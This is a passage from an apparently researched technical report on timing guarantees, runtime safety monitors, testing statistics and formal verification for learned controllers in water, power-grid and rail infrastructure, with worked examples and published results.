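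Swami then added memory use, wireless traffic and disk writing, and raised the CPU load to 75%. The average response time reached 104 ms, and the slowest 1% of answers took at least 165 ms. The answers did not change, so an accuracy test would not have detected the slowdown. The same network stayed below 11 ms on the computer's graphics processor (GPU). However, that version used different software and less precise arithmetic, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the processor.

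A time limit that 99% of answers meet is still a weak guarantee. A loop that runs 1,000 times a second completes 3.6 million cycles an hour. If every late cycle were dangerous, even SIL 1, which allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, would permit only about three late cycles in a trillion. Most loops can tolerate an isolated late cycle, but engineers must then show that late cycles don't come in long runs.

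For a hard deadline, engineers need the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest time a piece of code can take on given hardware. They can calculate an upper limit by analysing every path through the program together with a model of the processor. Or they can run the code many times and add a margin to the slowest result, but the tests may never trigger the real worst case.

Even simple models need this analysis. A decision tree, the building block of many of K-water's models, reaches its output by following one path through a series of yes-or-no tests. *WCDT* (2025) reports that existing methods for speeding up trees favour the most common paths. The WCET, however, depends on the slowest path, even if it is rarely used, as the path for a flood might be in a water plant.

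### Response time on a shared processor

Code that is fast enough on its own can still finish late if more urgent tasks keep interrupting it. For tasks with fixed priorities on one processor, engineers calculate the worst-case response time *R* as follows:

R = C + Σ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉Cⱼ

*C* is the task's own WCET. Each higher-priority task *j* runs once every *Tⱼ* and takes up to *Cⱼ*. The brackets mean rounding up, so ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ is the most times task *j* can start before the task in question finishes. Because *R* appears on both sides, engineers start with R = C and repeat the calculation until the result stops changing.

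Suppose a controller reads its sensors every 4 ms, which takes 1 ms, and handles messages every 10 ms, which takes 2 ms. A neural network with a lower priority must produce an answer every 20 ms. If it needs 5 ms of computing:

- Starting from R = 5, the next value is 5 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 9.
- With R = 9, the result is 5 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 10.
- With R = 10, the result is again 10, so the network finishes within 10 ms.

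If the network occasionally needs 12 ms, the values run from 12 to 19 and then 21, which is past the deadline. Over 20 ms, the other two tasks can take 5 + 4 = 9 ms, which leaves the network 11. An engineer who had timed only typical runs would have seen the processor idle 30% of the time and might have concluded that there was plenty of spare time.

The equation holds only if urgent tasks can interrupt the network immediately. If part of the network's work can't be interrupted, urgent tasks have to wait for it to finish, and engineers must add the longest such wait to the tasks' response times.

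### Small networks with predictable timing

A small neural network's running time can be easier to predict than that of much conventional software. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, ran forty tiny networks on a 128-megahertz microcontroller. The networks could balance a pole on a moving cart or fly a small drone. Depending on its size, a network took 10 to 259 microseconds per decision, and repeated runs of the same network varied by less than 25 nanoseconds (0.025 microseconds). The variation is small because the networks have a fixed size and no branches that depend on the data, so the processor carries out the same steps for every input. At 100 decisions a second, even the slowest network used under 3% of the available time.

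The 25 nanoseconds is a standard deviation over 1,000 runs, not a proven upper limit, but an engineer has a good chance of calculating that limit for such a simple processor. A decision can also be on time and still be wrong. In flight tests, one of the two designs crashed the drone at both control speeds the team tried.

Engineers can't reliably work out a network's speed from its size. *Does per-frame early exit pay?* (2026) reports tests of ten networks on an STM32N6, a microcontroller with a built-in AI accelerator. The time per million operations ranged from 82 to 137 µs. In one case, eight times as many operations took only 3.1 times as long.

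For larger neural networks, hardware designers can make the chip's timing predictable. *MultiVic* (2025) describes a processor with several cores, each with its own local memory. A separate core delivers data to them on a fixed schedule, so engineers can calculate a worst-case execution time (WCET) for each part and combine the results. They still have to assume a worst case for the main memory that all the cores share.

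### Shared graphics processors

Some of the most detailed timing measurements come from nuclear fusion, where control computers also have to respond within milliseconds. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, tested eleven networks on a control computer at DIII-D, a US fusion facility. They compared one CPU core with an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. The table gives the time within which a network returned 99% of its answers when it ran alone.

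| Network's task | Parameters (numbers set in training) | One CPU core | A100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting instabilities at the plasma's edge | 3,000 | 3.6 µs | 28 µs |
| Estimating missing measurements | 123,000 | 21 µs | 36 µs |
| Reconstructing the plasma's state | 160,000 | 102 µs | 216 µs |
| Predicting the path of a heating beam | 745,000 | 96 µs | 90 µs |
| Predicting the output of a particle detector | 1.4 million | 203 µs | 82 µs |

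The GPU is slower for small networks because copying data and starting the calculation take a fixed amount of time for every answer. Most of the learned components that might run inside a PLC or relay are small, so a GPU may not help them.

Sharing the hardware caused much larger delays. Chen and colleagues ran the plasma reconstruction network 1,000 times a second on a CPU core while four other programs kept the core busy. The network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines, and a typical answer came about 5.3 seconds late. The GPU version missed 18,937 because it also needs a CPU core to start each calculation. When the team gave the network real-time priority, an operating-system setting that lets it run before ordinary programs, it missed none, and the slowest CPU answer took 343 µs.

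That is a strong argument for real-time priority, but each run lasted only 20 seconds. If misses are independent, a run of 20,000 cycles with no misses cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, an average of one miss every seven seconds.

Priorities worked less well on the GPU, which can't interrupt a calculation once it has started. When the A100 ran all eleven networks together, large ones held up small ones, and about 9% of the answers due every millisecond were late. The team then merged the networks that run at the same rate into a single program. This met every deadline, but the small networks took 823 µs instead of a few dozen or a few hundred.

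Reducing the load on the GPU could also cause delays. After the team moved the small networks to the CPU, one large network missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines, although it had missed none when it shared the GPU with all the others. Between bursts of work, the GPU had sometimes lowered its clock speed to save power. Testing each network by itself would not have predicted this, so Chen and colleagues recommend testing all the networks together at their real rates.

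Another approach is to divide the GPU into partitions. According to *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026), ISO/IEC TR 5469 proposes having several different networks vote on an answer. Running them all on one GPU saves hardware but makes them compete for the GPU, so partitioning becomes more relevant to safety. Martín and colleagues found that hardware partitions on an A100 kept missed deadlines close to zero for a medium-sized network, but some larger networks still often missed theirs.

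Partitioning the processor in software worked poorly on the Jetson Orin Nano. With two networks running, the computer approached its power limit of about 20 watts and cut its GPU's clock speed to around half. The same method worked almost perfectly on a larger Jetson with a higher power limit. Partitioning the processor is therefore not enough if the partitions share a power supply. A hot cabinet beside a railway line could cause similar slowdowns.

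Rare slow periods are also easy to miss in testing. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) reports that in one of five runs under memory pressure, a neural network on a Jetson's CPU settled into a consistently slow mode. If one run in five behaves this way, a team that tested four runs would have a 41% chance of missing it. The computer's own timing records could also fail under load, so the experimenters checked them against external hardware.

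### Cloud links and language models

A cloud service is too far away for the fastest tasks. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a signal to a data centre 500 kilometres away and back takes at least 5 ms, which already exceeds the limit for a trip message. Network equipment and other customers' work add delays that the operator can't control. CISA lists latency among the risks of connecting AI to cloud-based SCADA.

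Language models pose a further problem because their answers vary in length. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At 50 tokens a second, a 20-token answer takes 0.4 seconds and a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds. The same question can lead to either, especially if the model writes out its reasoning first. An operator can cap the length, but this may cut off the answer before the useful part.

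A language model could still meet the deadline for a slow task, such as proposing a chlorine dose every five minutes. The PLC would need a rule for late answers, such as keeping the last accepted dose, and engineers would have to decide how long that dose remains safe as the river changes. Thapa and colleagues say existing AI and cybersecurity frameworks offer limited guidance on safety-critical timing.

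### The time cost of authenticating messages

In their basic form, GOOSE messages carry no proof of who sent them, so an intruder on the substation's network can forge a trip command. Adding that proof takes time, which counts toward the same 3 ms limit.

The first version of the relevant security standard, IEC 62351-6, recommended digital signatures in 2007. Checking a signature takes several milliseconds, according to Hussain and colleagues, so the 2020 version switched to message authentication codes. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from the message. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ.

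Herath and colleagues measured the delay on an ordinary computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. Checking a tag took 0.38 ms on average and 0.64 ms at most. A replayed message, which an attacker records and sends again, passes this check because its tag is genuine. The team therefore added rules that check whether messages arrive in the right order, which raised the maximum to 0.88 ms. They put the total added delay, including creating the tag, at under 2 ms. That meets the limit but could use up to two-thirds of it, although dedicated hardware should be faster. They note that intrusion detectors based on machine learning had not yet been shown to block a bad message in time.

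Hussain and colleagues compared several authentication codes for current and voltage readings on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. For a short message, the widely used HMAC took 9.8 µs on average and the lightweight Chaskey-12 took 0.5 µs. But preparing and sending the whole message took 72 µs even with Chaskey-12, so the choice of code makes little difference to most formats. Seven of the eight formats allow that much time. The fastest sends a message every 10.4 µs and would need better hardware whatever code it used.

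### Attacks on clocks and network delay

An attacker can also cause harm by delaying genuine messages. In one of Herath and colleagues' tests, an attacker flooded the network with 1,000 false messages a second, compared with well below 100 in normal traffic. The authentication check rejected them all without congestion. Used alone, the ordering rules fell out of sequence and began to reject genuine messages too.

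Authentication did not help when the attacker dropped messages instead. Suppose a relay sends a trip command, repeats it after 2 ms, and then doubles the interval before each further repeat. If an attacker who controls a network switch discards the first four copies, the fifth arrives 30 ms after the first was sent. The 62 ms reserve in the earlier example would cover that delay. If the attacker discards six copies, the seventh arrives after 126 ms, and the breaker opens too late. Every message that arrives is genuine, so the authentication check raises no alarm. The ordering rules detected the missing messages in the test but couldn't replace them. Herath and colleagues suggest sending messages over two separate network paths.

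Attackers can also target clocks. Some relays compare the current measured at the same moment at both ends of a line, since a difference suggests that current is escaping through a fault. On a 50-hertz grid, a clock error of 1 ms shifts one reading by 18° of the cycle, which makes a healthy line appear to be losing about 31% of its current. Depending on its settings, the relay could disconnect the line.

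An attacker may be able to cause such an error without forging any messages. Devices that synchronise their clocks over a network usually rely on messages taking equally long in both directions. If an attacker delays messages by 2 ms in one direction only, the clock shifts by 1 ms, and every message still passes its authentication check. To detect the shift, the device needs a second source of time that does not depend on the same network.

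## Limiting a learned controller with a simpler safety system

A learned controller can meet every deadline and still choose a dangerous setting. Engineers usually can't prove that a large neural network will never do this, so they add a simpler monitor that they can check. This approach is called runtime assurance, and the monitor overrides the controller before the process leaves safe limits.

### The Simplex architecture

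The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. A complex controller normally runs the process, a simpler, verified controller is the backup, and a monitor switches between them. The complex part can be a neural network, a large conventional program or a person. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's judgement, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

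The monitor predicts where a command would take the process, and rejects the command if the backup could no longer restore safety from there. It doesn't need to work out whether the command is a good one. States from which the backup can still succeed are called recoverable, and there are fewer of them than safe states. For example, a train travelling at 40 metres per second, 500 metres before a red signal, is still in a safe state, but that state isn't recoverable because the train needs 1,000 metres to stop.

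Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws with more than 25 years of service on the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

Sha writes that for such a design to work, engineers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the rest, that the simple part runs on time, and that the simple part works despite every fault the design assumes could occur. A neural network that shares a processor with its own monitor could corrupt the monitor or make it run late.

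### When to switch: a tank and a train

Suppose a learned controller sets the inlet valve of a water tank that overflows at 5.00 metres. The backup simply closes the valve. Engineers can find the switching point by working backwards from the overflow:

- The valve takes 60 seconds to close. The level rises by at most 0.5 mm a second, so it can rise 30 mm in that time.
- The monitor runs every 10 seconds, so the level can rise another 5 mm before the next check.
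- The sensor may read 50 mm too low.

These add up to 85 mm, so the monitor must switch when the sensor reads 4.915 metres. More than half of the margin comes from the sensor. Running the monitor twice as often would reduce the margin by only 2.5 mm, while using a sensor accurate to 1 cm would reduce it by 40 mm.

For a train, the recoverable states depend on speed as well as position. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, show how to turn a mathematically proven braking rule into a monitor for a learned driver. The driver may accelerate only if

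x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

Here *x* is the train's position, *v* its speed, *A* its acceleration, *B* its braking deceleration, *T* the longest time until the next check, and *e* the point where it must stop. The first three terms give the train's position if it accelerates until the next check. The last term is the braking distance from that higher speed. At 40 metres per second, with *A* = 0.5, *B* = 0.8 and *T* = 1 second, the train needs about 1,065 metres of track. If less remains, the monitor overrides the driver and brakes.

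Many processes are too complicated for engineers to calculate the recoverable states exactly, so they use a cautious estimate. If the estimate is too cautious, the monitor switches earlier than necessary and the plant loses performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss by analysing several backup controllers in advance and letting the monitor choose among them. On a small mobile robot, the monitor took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst. The worst case used less than 10% of the control period but was almost 150 times the average, so a monitor needs its own worst-case timing analysis.

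### Filters, fixed limits and separate safety systems

Switching is abrupt. A safety filter instead makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the process safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the safe limits and zero at the edge. If the state *x* changes at a rate F(x) + G(x)u, where *u* is the command, the filter looks for a command that satisfies this condition, as Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, state it:

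∇h(x)ᵀ(F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is how fast the safety margin *h* would change under the command. The function α is zero when *h* is zero and increases as *h* increases. The process may therefore approach its limit, but it must slow down as it gets closer and may not go past it.

For the tank, let *h* be the level's distance below 5.00 metres and α(h) be 0.002*h* per second. At 4.90 metres, *h* is 100 mm, so the level may rise by up to 0.2 mm a second, and at 4.99 metres by only 0.02 mm a second. Below 4.75 metres the filter never intervenes, because even the fastest possible rise satisfies the condition. A real filter would also need to allow for the slow valve and the inaccurate sensor.

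Jäger and colleagues note that small fluctuations near the limit can turn a filter's correction on and off rapidly, which wears out valves and other actuators. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and there may be no solution if the equipment isn't powerful enough. Blending the two controllers' commands instead gives smoother behaviour, but it is harder to prove safe because the commands can cancel each other out.

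Fixed limits on outputs, such as the PLC's permitted range for the chlorine dose, are much simpler. They need no model of the process, but they also don't account for its current state. A half-open inlet valve is harmless when the tank is at 3 metres but dangerous at 4.95 metres. A fixed limit strict enough to be safe at 4.95 metres would restrict the controller unnecessarily most of the time.

An independent SIS can still act if the monitor fails, but its limit has to be far enough from the monitor's. Suppose an SIS with a faster valve trips at a reading of 4.98 metres, and its sensor may read 1 cm too high. The SIS could trip when the true level is 4.97 metres. To keep the level below that, the monitor must switch to the backup at 4.885 metres instead of 4.915. Otherwise, a routine switch could also trip the SIS.

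A plant with a learned controller can combine several of these methods. According to Egawa and Mariani, the draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469 proposed a conventional backup or a supervisor that limits the AI's actions. It proposed redundant networks, which vote on an answer, only where neither was available.

### Experiments on water, power and rail

Limits often reduce the savings that make a learned controller attractive. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated a year of pumping to rooftop tanks on 20 buildings. A small neural network chose how much water to pump each hour. In the bounded version, the software adjusted the network's choices so that the accumulated risk never exceeded 1.4 times a conventional controller's. The risk score rose with the power load and as the water level moved away from half full.

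| Controller | Average energy cost | Worst risk ratio | Worst risk ratio, unfamiliar demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | $6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| Bounded neural network | $6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Conventional controller | $7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |

The bounded network never broke its constraint, but the constraint eliminated about 60% of the network's energy savings. The constraint also limited risk only to 1.4 times that of the conventional controller, so the network's risk could rise if the conventional controller's did. When the team added random noise to the water demand, the conventional controller's worst ratio doubled and the bounded network's rose too. Another conventional controller had a worst ratio of 1.14 at almost the same energy cost, although it needed an accurate forecast of the next hour's demand.

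*Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (Kley-Holsteg, 2026) tested full switching in a simulation with data from a German water supplier. The main controller was an optimiser that used forecasts of demand and electricity prices, not a learned controller. It cut costs by up to 9% compared with a policy that ignored price changes. If the system crossed a critical limit, a conventional policy took over for the rest of the run. This backup was given the exact future demand to represent operators' experience, so a real one would probably do worse.

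In power grids, the results depended heavily on what the backup could do. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained neural networks to reconfigure a small simulated grid, then forced lines out of service. A shield simulated each action one step ahead and replaced it with no action if it would overload a line. Without the shield, the grid survived about 50 of 200 steps on average, and the peak load on a line averaged 1.21 times its limit. With the shield, average survival rose to 158 steps, but the peak load was still 1.14 times the limit. This is probably because the shield's fallback, doing nothing, can't remove an existing overload.

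A two-level version, in which the network chose broader goals and the shield checked the resulting actions, survived all 200 steps with a peak of 0.85. The shield rejected about one action every four runs, down from 24 per run, so much of the improvement came from changing the learned controller rather than the shield. On a larger grid, a network without a shield did about as well as the full design, with peaks of 0.88 and 0.87. Malik averaged the outage tests over only 20 runs, so these figures are rough.

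*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) also reports that its learned controller reduced voltage violations but did not eliminate them, with the violation ratio falling to below 0.005 from between 0.015 and 0.043.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that a valid safety filter prevented all violations without reducing performance in simulated benchmark tasks outside infrastructure. An approximate filter reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

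There is less evidence for rail. Feng and colleagues tested their method on simulated trains. *Algorithmic Energy Management in Constrained Railway Traction Networks* (2026), a systematic review, found no eligible study of learned control for several trains that draw on a shared power supply, and no settled method for verifying that such control is safe.

### How much assurance the learned part still needs

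Runtime assurance seems to make the quality of the learned controller irrelevant to safety, because even a terrible network is safe if the monitor blocks every dangerous command. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such systems, write in *GURU* (2026) that guidance in nuclear power, aviation and space is converging on this pattern. They argue that a model's confidence in its answers can't replace an independent check, because the model can be confidently wrong about conditions it has never seen.

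The argument is sound if the monitor and backup never fail. If they fail 1 time in 100 and the learned controller needs them every day, the tank overflows between three and four times a year. As with the dosing pump's cut-out, operators therefore need evidence of how often the learned controller will need the monitor and backup.

That rate may be high even for a competent network, because a controller that saves money by filling the tank when electricity is cheap will often bring the level close to the limit. The monitor checks only for dangers its designers thought of. A monitor designed only to prevent overflows won't stop the controller from leaving the tank nearly empty before a fire.

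The monitor and the controller can fail together if they share equipment, just as a clogged sensor can stop the dosing pump's alarm from sounding. The tank's 5 cm allowance covers an inaccurate sensor but not a stuck one. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a Simplex layout does not by itself establish that the two parts are independent. Engineers must also analyse shared power, processors, communication, timing and memory. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience from the nuclear industry, where the main concern about joint failures is software faults shared by identical copies. The usual defence is to build the two parts differently.

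### When the model of the process is wrong

The tank's switching point is based on a maximum rise of 0.5 mm a second. If a stuck valve upstream lets the level rise 2 mm a second, it will climb 14 cm in the 70 seconds the monitor and valve may need to respond. The tank will overflow even if the sensor is perfect.

The train has a similar weakness. Suppose wet leaves reduce its deceleration from 0.8 to 0.6 metres per second squared. If the monitor lets it accelerate with 1,065 metres left, it will overrun the stopping point by about 340 metres, even though the proof is correct.

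Physical faults can cause the same problem, because they change how the process responds. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, points out that the original Simplex design may then stop working, and proposes a version that handles physical and software failures together.

Feng and colleagues offer a partial solution for trains. Their adaptive monitor starts with a pessimistic estimate of braking performance and relaxes it as the train measures its acceleration. Because the measurements are noisy, designers choose in advance how much total risk of a wrong estimate to accept. But this version assumes that braking performance, though unknown, is constant, and a sudden slippery stretch would violate that assumption.

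Simplified models can also understate the effects of delay. In Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's grid simulations, filters that took too long to respond let the frequency pass its limit. This happened at shorter response times in a detailed model than in the simpler one used for the design. These filters also depend on how fast the frequency is changing, and calculating that rate amplifies measurement noise. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) therefore recommends designing the measurement and the filter together.

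### False switching

A monitor can also switch when nothing is wrong. The tank monitor makes about 3.15 million checks a year. If electrical noise produces a false high reading once in 100,000 checks, the monitor will close the inlet valve unnecessarily about 32 times a year. If one closure in 20 lets the tank drain far enough to trip a low-level SIS, the SIS will get about 1.6 extra demands a year. These alone exceed the one demand a year on which the low-demand SIL targets are based. Operators tired of false alarms may also disable the monitor.

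One remedy is to wait for two high readings in a row. This takes 10 more seconds, so the switching point falls by 5 mm to 4.910 metres. If the errors are independent, the plant should expect a false switch about once in 3,000 years. A sensor that sticks at a high reading would still cause one, because its errors are not independent.

Engineers also need a rule for when to return control to the learned controller. If it takes over as soon as the level drops below the switching point, it may refill the tank immediately and trigger another switch. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the level to fall further first, for example to 4.80 metres.

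### Processes that cannot simply stop

Closing a valve or stopping a train usually ends the danger, but a power grid can't be safely stopped in the same way, because generation has to match demand continuously. The grid's backup controller must keep running it, as an aircraft's backup keeps flying the plane, and it needs reserve power to do so.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese simulated a grid with 39 connection points, called buses, and suddenly added 525 megawatts of demand. Their filters adjusted the inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. With enough power available, the filters kept the frequency at every inverter within 0.07 hertz of normal, which conventional control alone did not do. When the researchers capped the inverters' power, two inverters reached their maximum and the frequency at one bus fell below the limit.

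These filters corrected conventional controls, but a learned controller would face the same constraint. It could sell the energy in a grid's batteries during the afternoon without ever breaching a frequency limit, and leave the backup with no stored energy to use in the evening. The monitor therefore has to protect the reserves as well as the frequency.

Sometimes two safety rules conflict. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated mine pump that must run when the water is high but stay off when there is methane. A fixed shield worked in training, where its assumptions held and prevented a conflict, but failed in deployment when the rules conflicted. An adaptive shield succeeded by delaying pumping until the methane cleared, which works only if the methane clears before the mine floods.

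A protection relay can trip when it shouldn't or fail to trip when it should. A conventional relay beside a learned one can catch faults the learned one misses, but it can't undo a false trip. If the line disconnects only when both relays signal a trip, false trips become rarer, but either relay can prevent a necessary one.

The dosing pump could switch to a fixed dose for each cubic metre of water, but that dose is most likely to be wrong when the water is unusual, as in a flood, which is also when a learned controller is most likely to need a backup.

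### People as the last backup

If the automatic backup also fails, people have to run the process by hand, as some utilities did after cyberattacks in 2026. Whether this is possible depends first on how much time they have. Nobody can act fast enough to take over from a relay during a fault. At the tank, suppose an operator needs 20 minutes to notice an alarm, reach the valve and close it. The level could rise 60 cm in that time, so the alarm would have to sound at 4.345 metres.

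Kley-Holsteg's simulation includes such an allowance by setting a critical lower limit that leaves enough water in storage for 45 minutes of unusually high demand with the pumps off. Reserving water in case people respond slowly reduces the possible cost savings, but it is much safer than assuming that somebody will react immediately.

People also lose skills they don't use. After years of automatic dosing, staff at a plant like K-water's may take longer to set a coagulant dose by hand, or make more mistakes. A more reliable controller gives them less practice, and the occasions when they have to step in will tend to be the hardest.

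*Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 696 industrial security professionals by the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training. In the survey, 40% did not know whether their critical operations could run by hand for more than 48 hours, 34% said they were partially capable, and only 15% said they could. These answers are opinions rather than test results, and security staff may know less about manual operation than the people who run the plant. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks.

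Senior executives were more optimistic in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT, and 62% expected it to run for a time on manual controls. The gap between the two surveys is hard to interpret because they asked different questions and SANS did not say how many executives took part.

Among the professionals, 68% said losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. Only 29% test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. According to the executives, 83% of programmes require IT security staff to attend incident drills, but only 58% require this of plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to run the plant by hand.

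## Testing and proving that a learned component is safe enough

Monitors, backups and operators can make up for a learned component's mistakes only if those mistakes are rare. The most direct evidence that they are rare is a long series of tests without a failure, but the series often has to be longer than anyone can run. Engineers therefore also use mathematical proofs and introduce the component gradually at the plant, then set out the whole argument in a safety case.

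### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a safety function fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of the other demands. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. Engineers commonly choose *n* so that a function with this failure probability would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and n ≈ 3/p

If a neural network replaced the dosing pump's cut-out and had to meet the same PFD target of 0.002, the rule would require 3 / 0.002 = 1,500 emergencies without a failure. In the earlier example, an overdose gets past the operator only once a century, so the plant would take 150,000 years to produce that many real emergencies, and almost all the tests would have to be artificial.

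A pass means that a function right at the limit would have failed at least once in 19 out of 20 such series, not that the tested function has a 95% probability of being good enough. A team that retrains its network after every failure and starts again gets repeated chances to pass by luck. If five successive networks each had a PFD of exactly 0.002, there would be a 23% chance that at least one passed.

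For a function that works continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of demands. To support a rate of one dangerous failure in a million hours, a component must run for about 3 million hours (342 years) without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year could reach that total in about seven months. But braking supervision at SIL 4 may fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours, and the same fleet would need 60 years to support that rate.

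These calculations assume that the tests are independent, that they resemble real conditions, and that the software stays the same. A thousand readings from one storm provide little more evidence than a single test. If the tests include few floods, even a long record without failures is weak evidence that the software will work during one.

### Retraining and drift

Retraining produces a different component, so the old version's record no longer applies directly and even modest claims become hard to support. To show that a learned controller has no more than the 0.1 dangerous failures a year assumed for an ordinary one, a plant would have to run it for 3 / 0.1 = 30 years without a dangerous failure. If the plant retrained the controller every year, it could show only that each version has fewer than about three dangerous failures a year, even if none occurred.

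Several plants can collect evidence faster than one. If K-water's 43 plants all ran identical software in similar conditions, they would accumulate 30 years of operation in about eight months. But the company trains its models on each plant's own data, so a good record at one plant is weaker evidence that the software is safe at another.

A model can also become less accurate when the river, the sensors or the customers change, even if its software stays the same. Engineers call this drift. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) warn in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that drift can reduce performance without any obvious failure, while ordinary measures such as processor and memory use stay normal. A dosing model could keep producing plausible doses on time even as those doses became steadily less suitable.

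One precaution is to compare incoming data with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ too much. Another is an automatic gate that blocks a retrained model if it misses its safety thresholds or if nobody can trace where it came from. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of such mechanisms and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic production settings. A gate can also miss problems that its tests don't cover. For example, if the tests include no floods, a model that has become worse at handling floods will pass.

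### Proving a property of a neural network

Tests check one input at a time, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a chosen region. An engineer supplies the network, the region (a range for each input) and a property that the output must always have.

Suppose a tiny network sets the chlorine dose from one input, *x*, which measures on a scale from 0 to 2 how much chlorine the incoming water uses up. The network has two neurons, and each outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

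h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

dose = 1 + 2h₁ − 2h₂

The engineer wants to prove that the dose stays between 1 and 4 milligrams per litre for every *x* from 0 to 2. The method is to push the range of *x* through the network, layer by layer:

- Over the whole range, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. The dose must then lie between 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and 1 + 4 − 0 = 5. These bounds are too wide to prove the property, because they combine values of h₁ and h₂ that never occur together.
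- The engineer therefore splits the range at 1. For *x* from 0 to 1, h₂ is zero, so the dose is 1 + 2x, which lies between 1 and 3.
- For *x* from 1 to 2, both sums are positive or zero, so the dose is 1 + 2x − 2(x − 1) = 3.

The two halves cover every possible input, so the property holds.

Software tools do the same for networks with many thousands of neurons. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how one leading tool bounds the output between linear functions of the inputs, then splits the region wherever the bounds are too loose. The tool can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a GPU. Within its time limit, it returns "true", "false" or "unknown", as *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) explains. An "unknown" gives the engineer no proof, but it does not mean that the network is unsafe.

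These tools have improved greatly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 of them. A long-standing benchmark has 186 properties of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per property. Image networks were harder to verify. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for a set of networks that recognise traffic signs, and the best tool found counterexamples to 36.

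Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to provide a valid counterexample, and the overall winner did so once. The organisers could usually detect a false proof only when another tool found a valid counterexample, so some false proofs may have gone unnoticed. Rounding adds uncertainty because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while a real network runs with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that separate software can check. Until then, an operator should at least run two different tools and leave a margin between the proven bound and the real limit.

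### Verified networks for power grids

Much of the work on infrastructure concerns optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that keep voltages and line currents within limits. Grid operators have to solve this problem repeatedly. A neural network can estimate the answer thousands of times faster than a conventional solver, but a bad estimate could overload a line.

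In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believed was the first framework for verifying neural networks in power systems, and tested it on grids of up to 162 buses (connection points). In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated worst-case guarantees for neural networks on grids of up to 300 buses. The guaranteed worst cases were up to ten times as bad as the violations that conventional methods found. They lay at the edges of the training range, so the researchers recommend training a network on a wider range of conditions than it will face in use.

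In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) extended this to 793 buses. They trained networks with three hidden layers to predict the voltage at every bus from power demand. In some training runs, they added a penalty based on the calculated worst case. The table shows how far a predicted voltage could go past its limit, as a fraction of the normal voltage.

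| Buses | Neurons per hidden layer | Time limit for the proof | Guaranteed ceiling, ordinary training | Guaranteed ceiling, with penalty | Worst found in 5,000 tests, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 100 s | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 100 | 100 s | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 150 | 300 s | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
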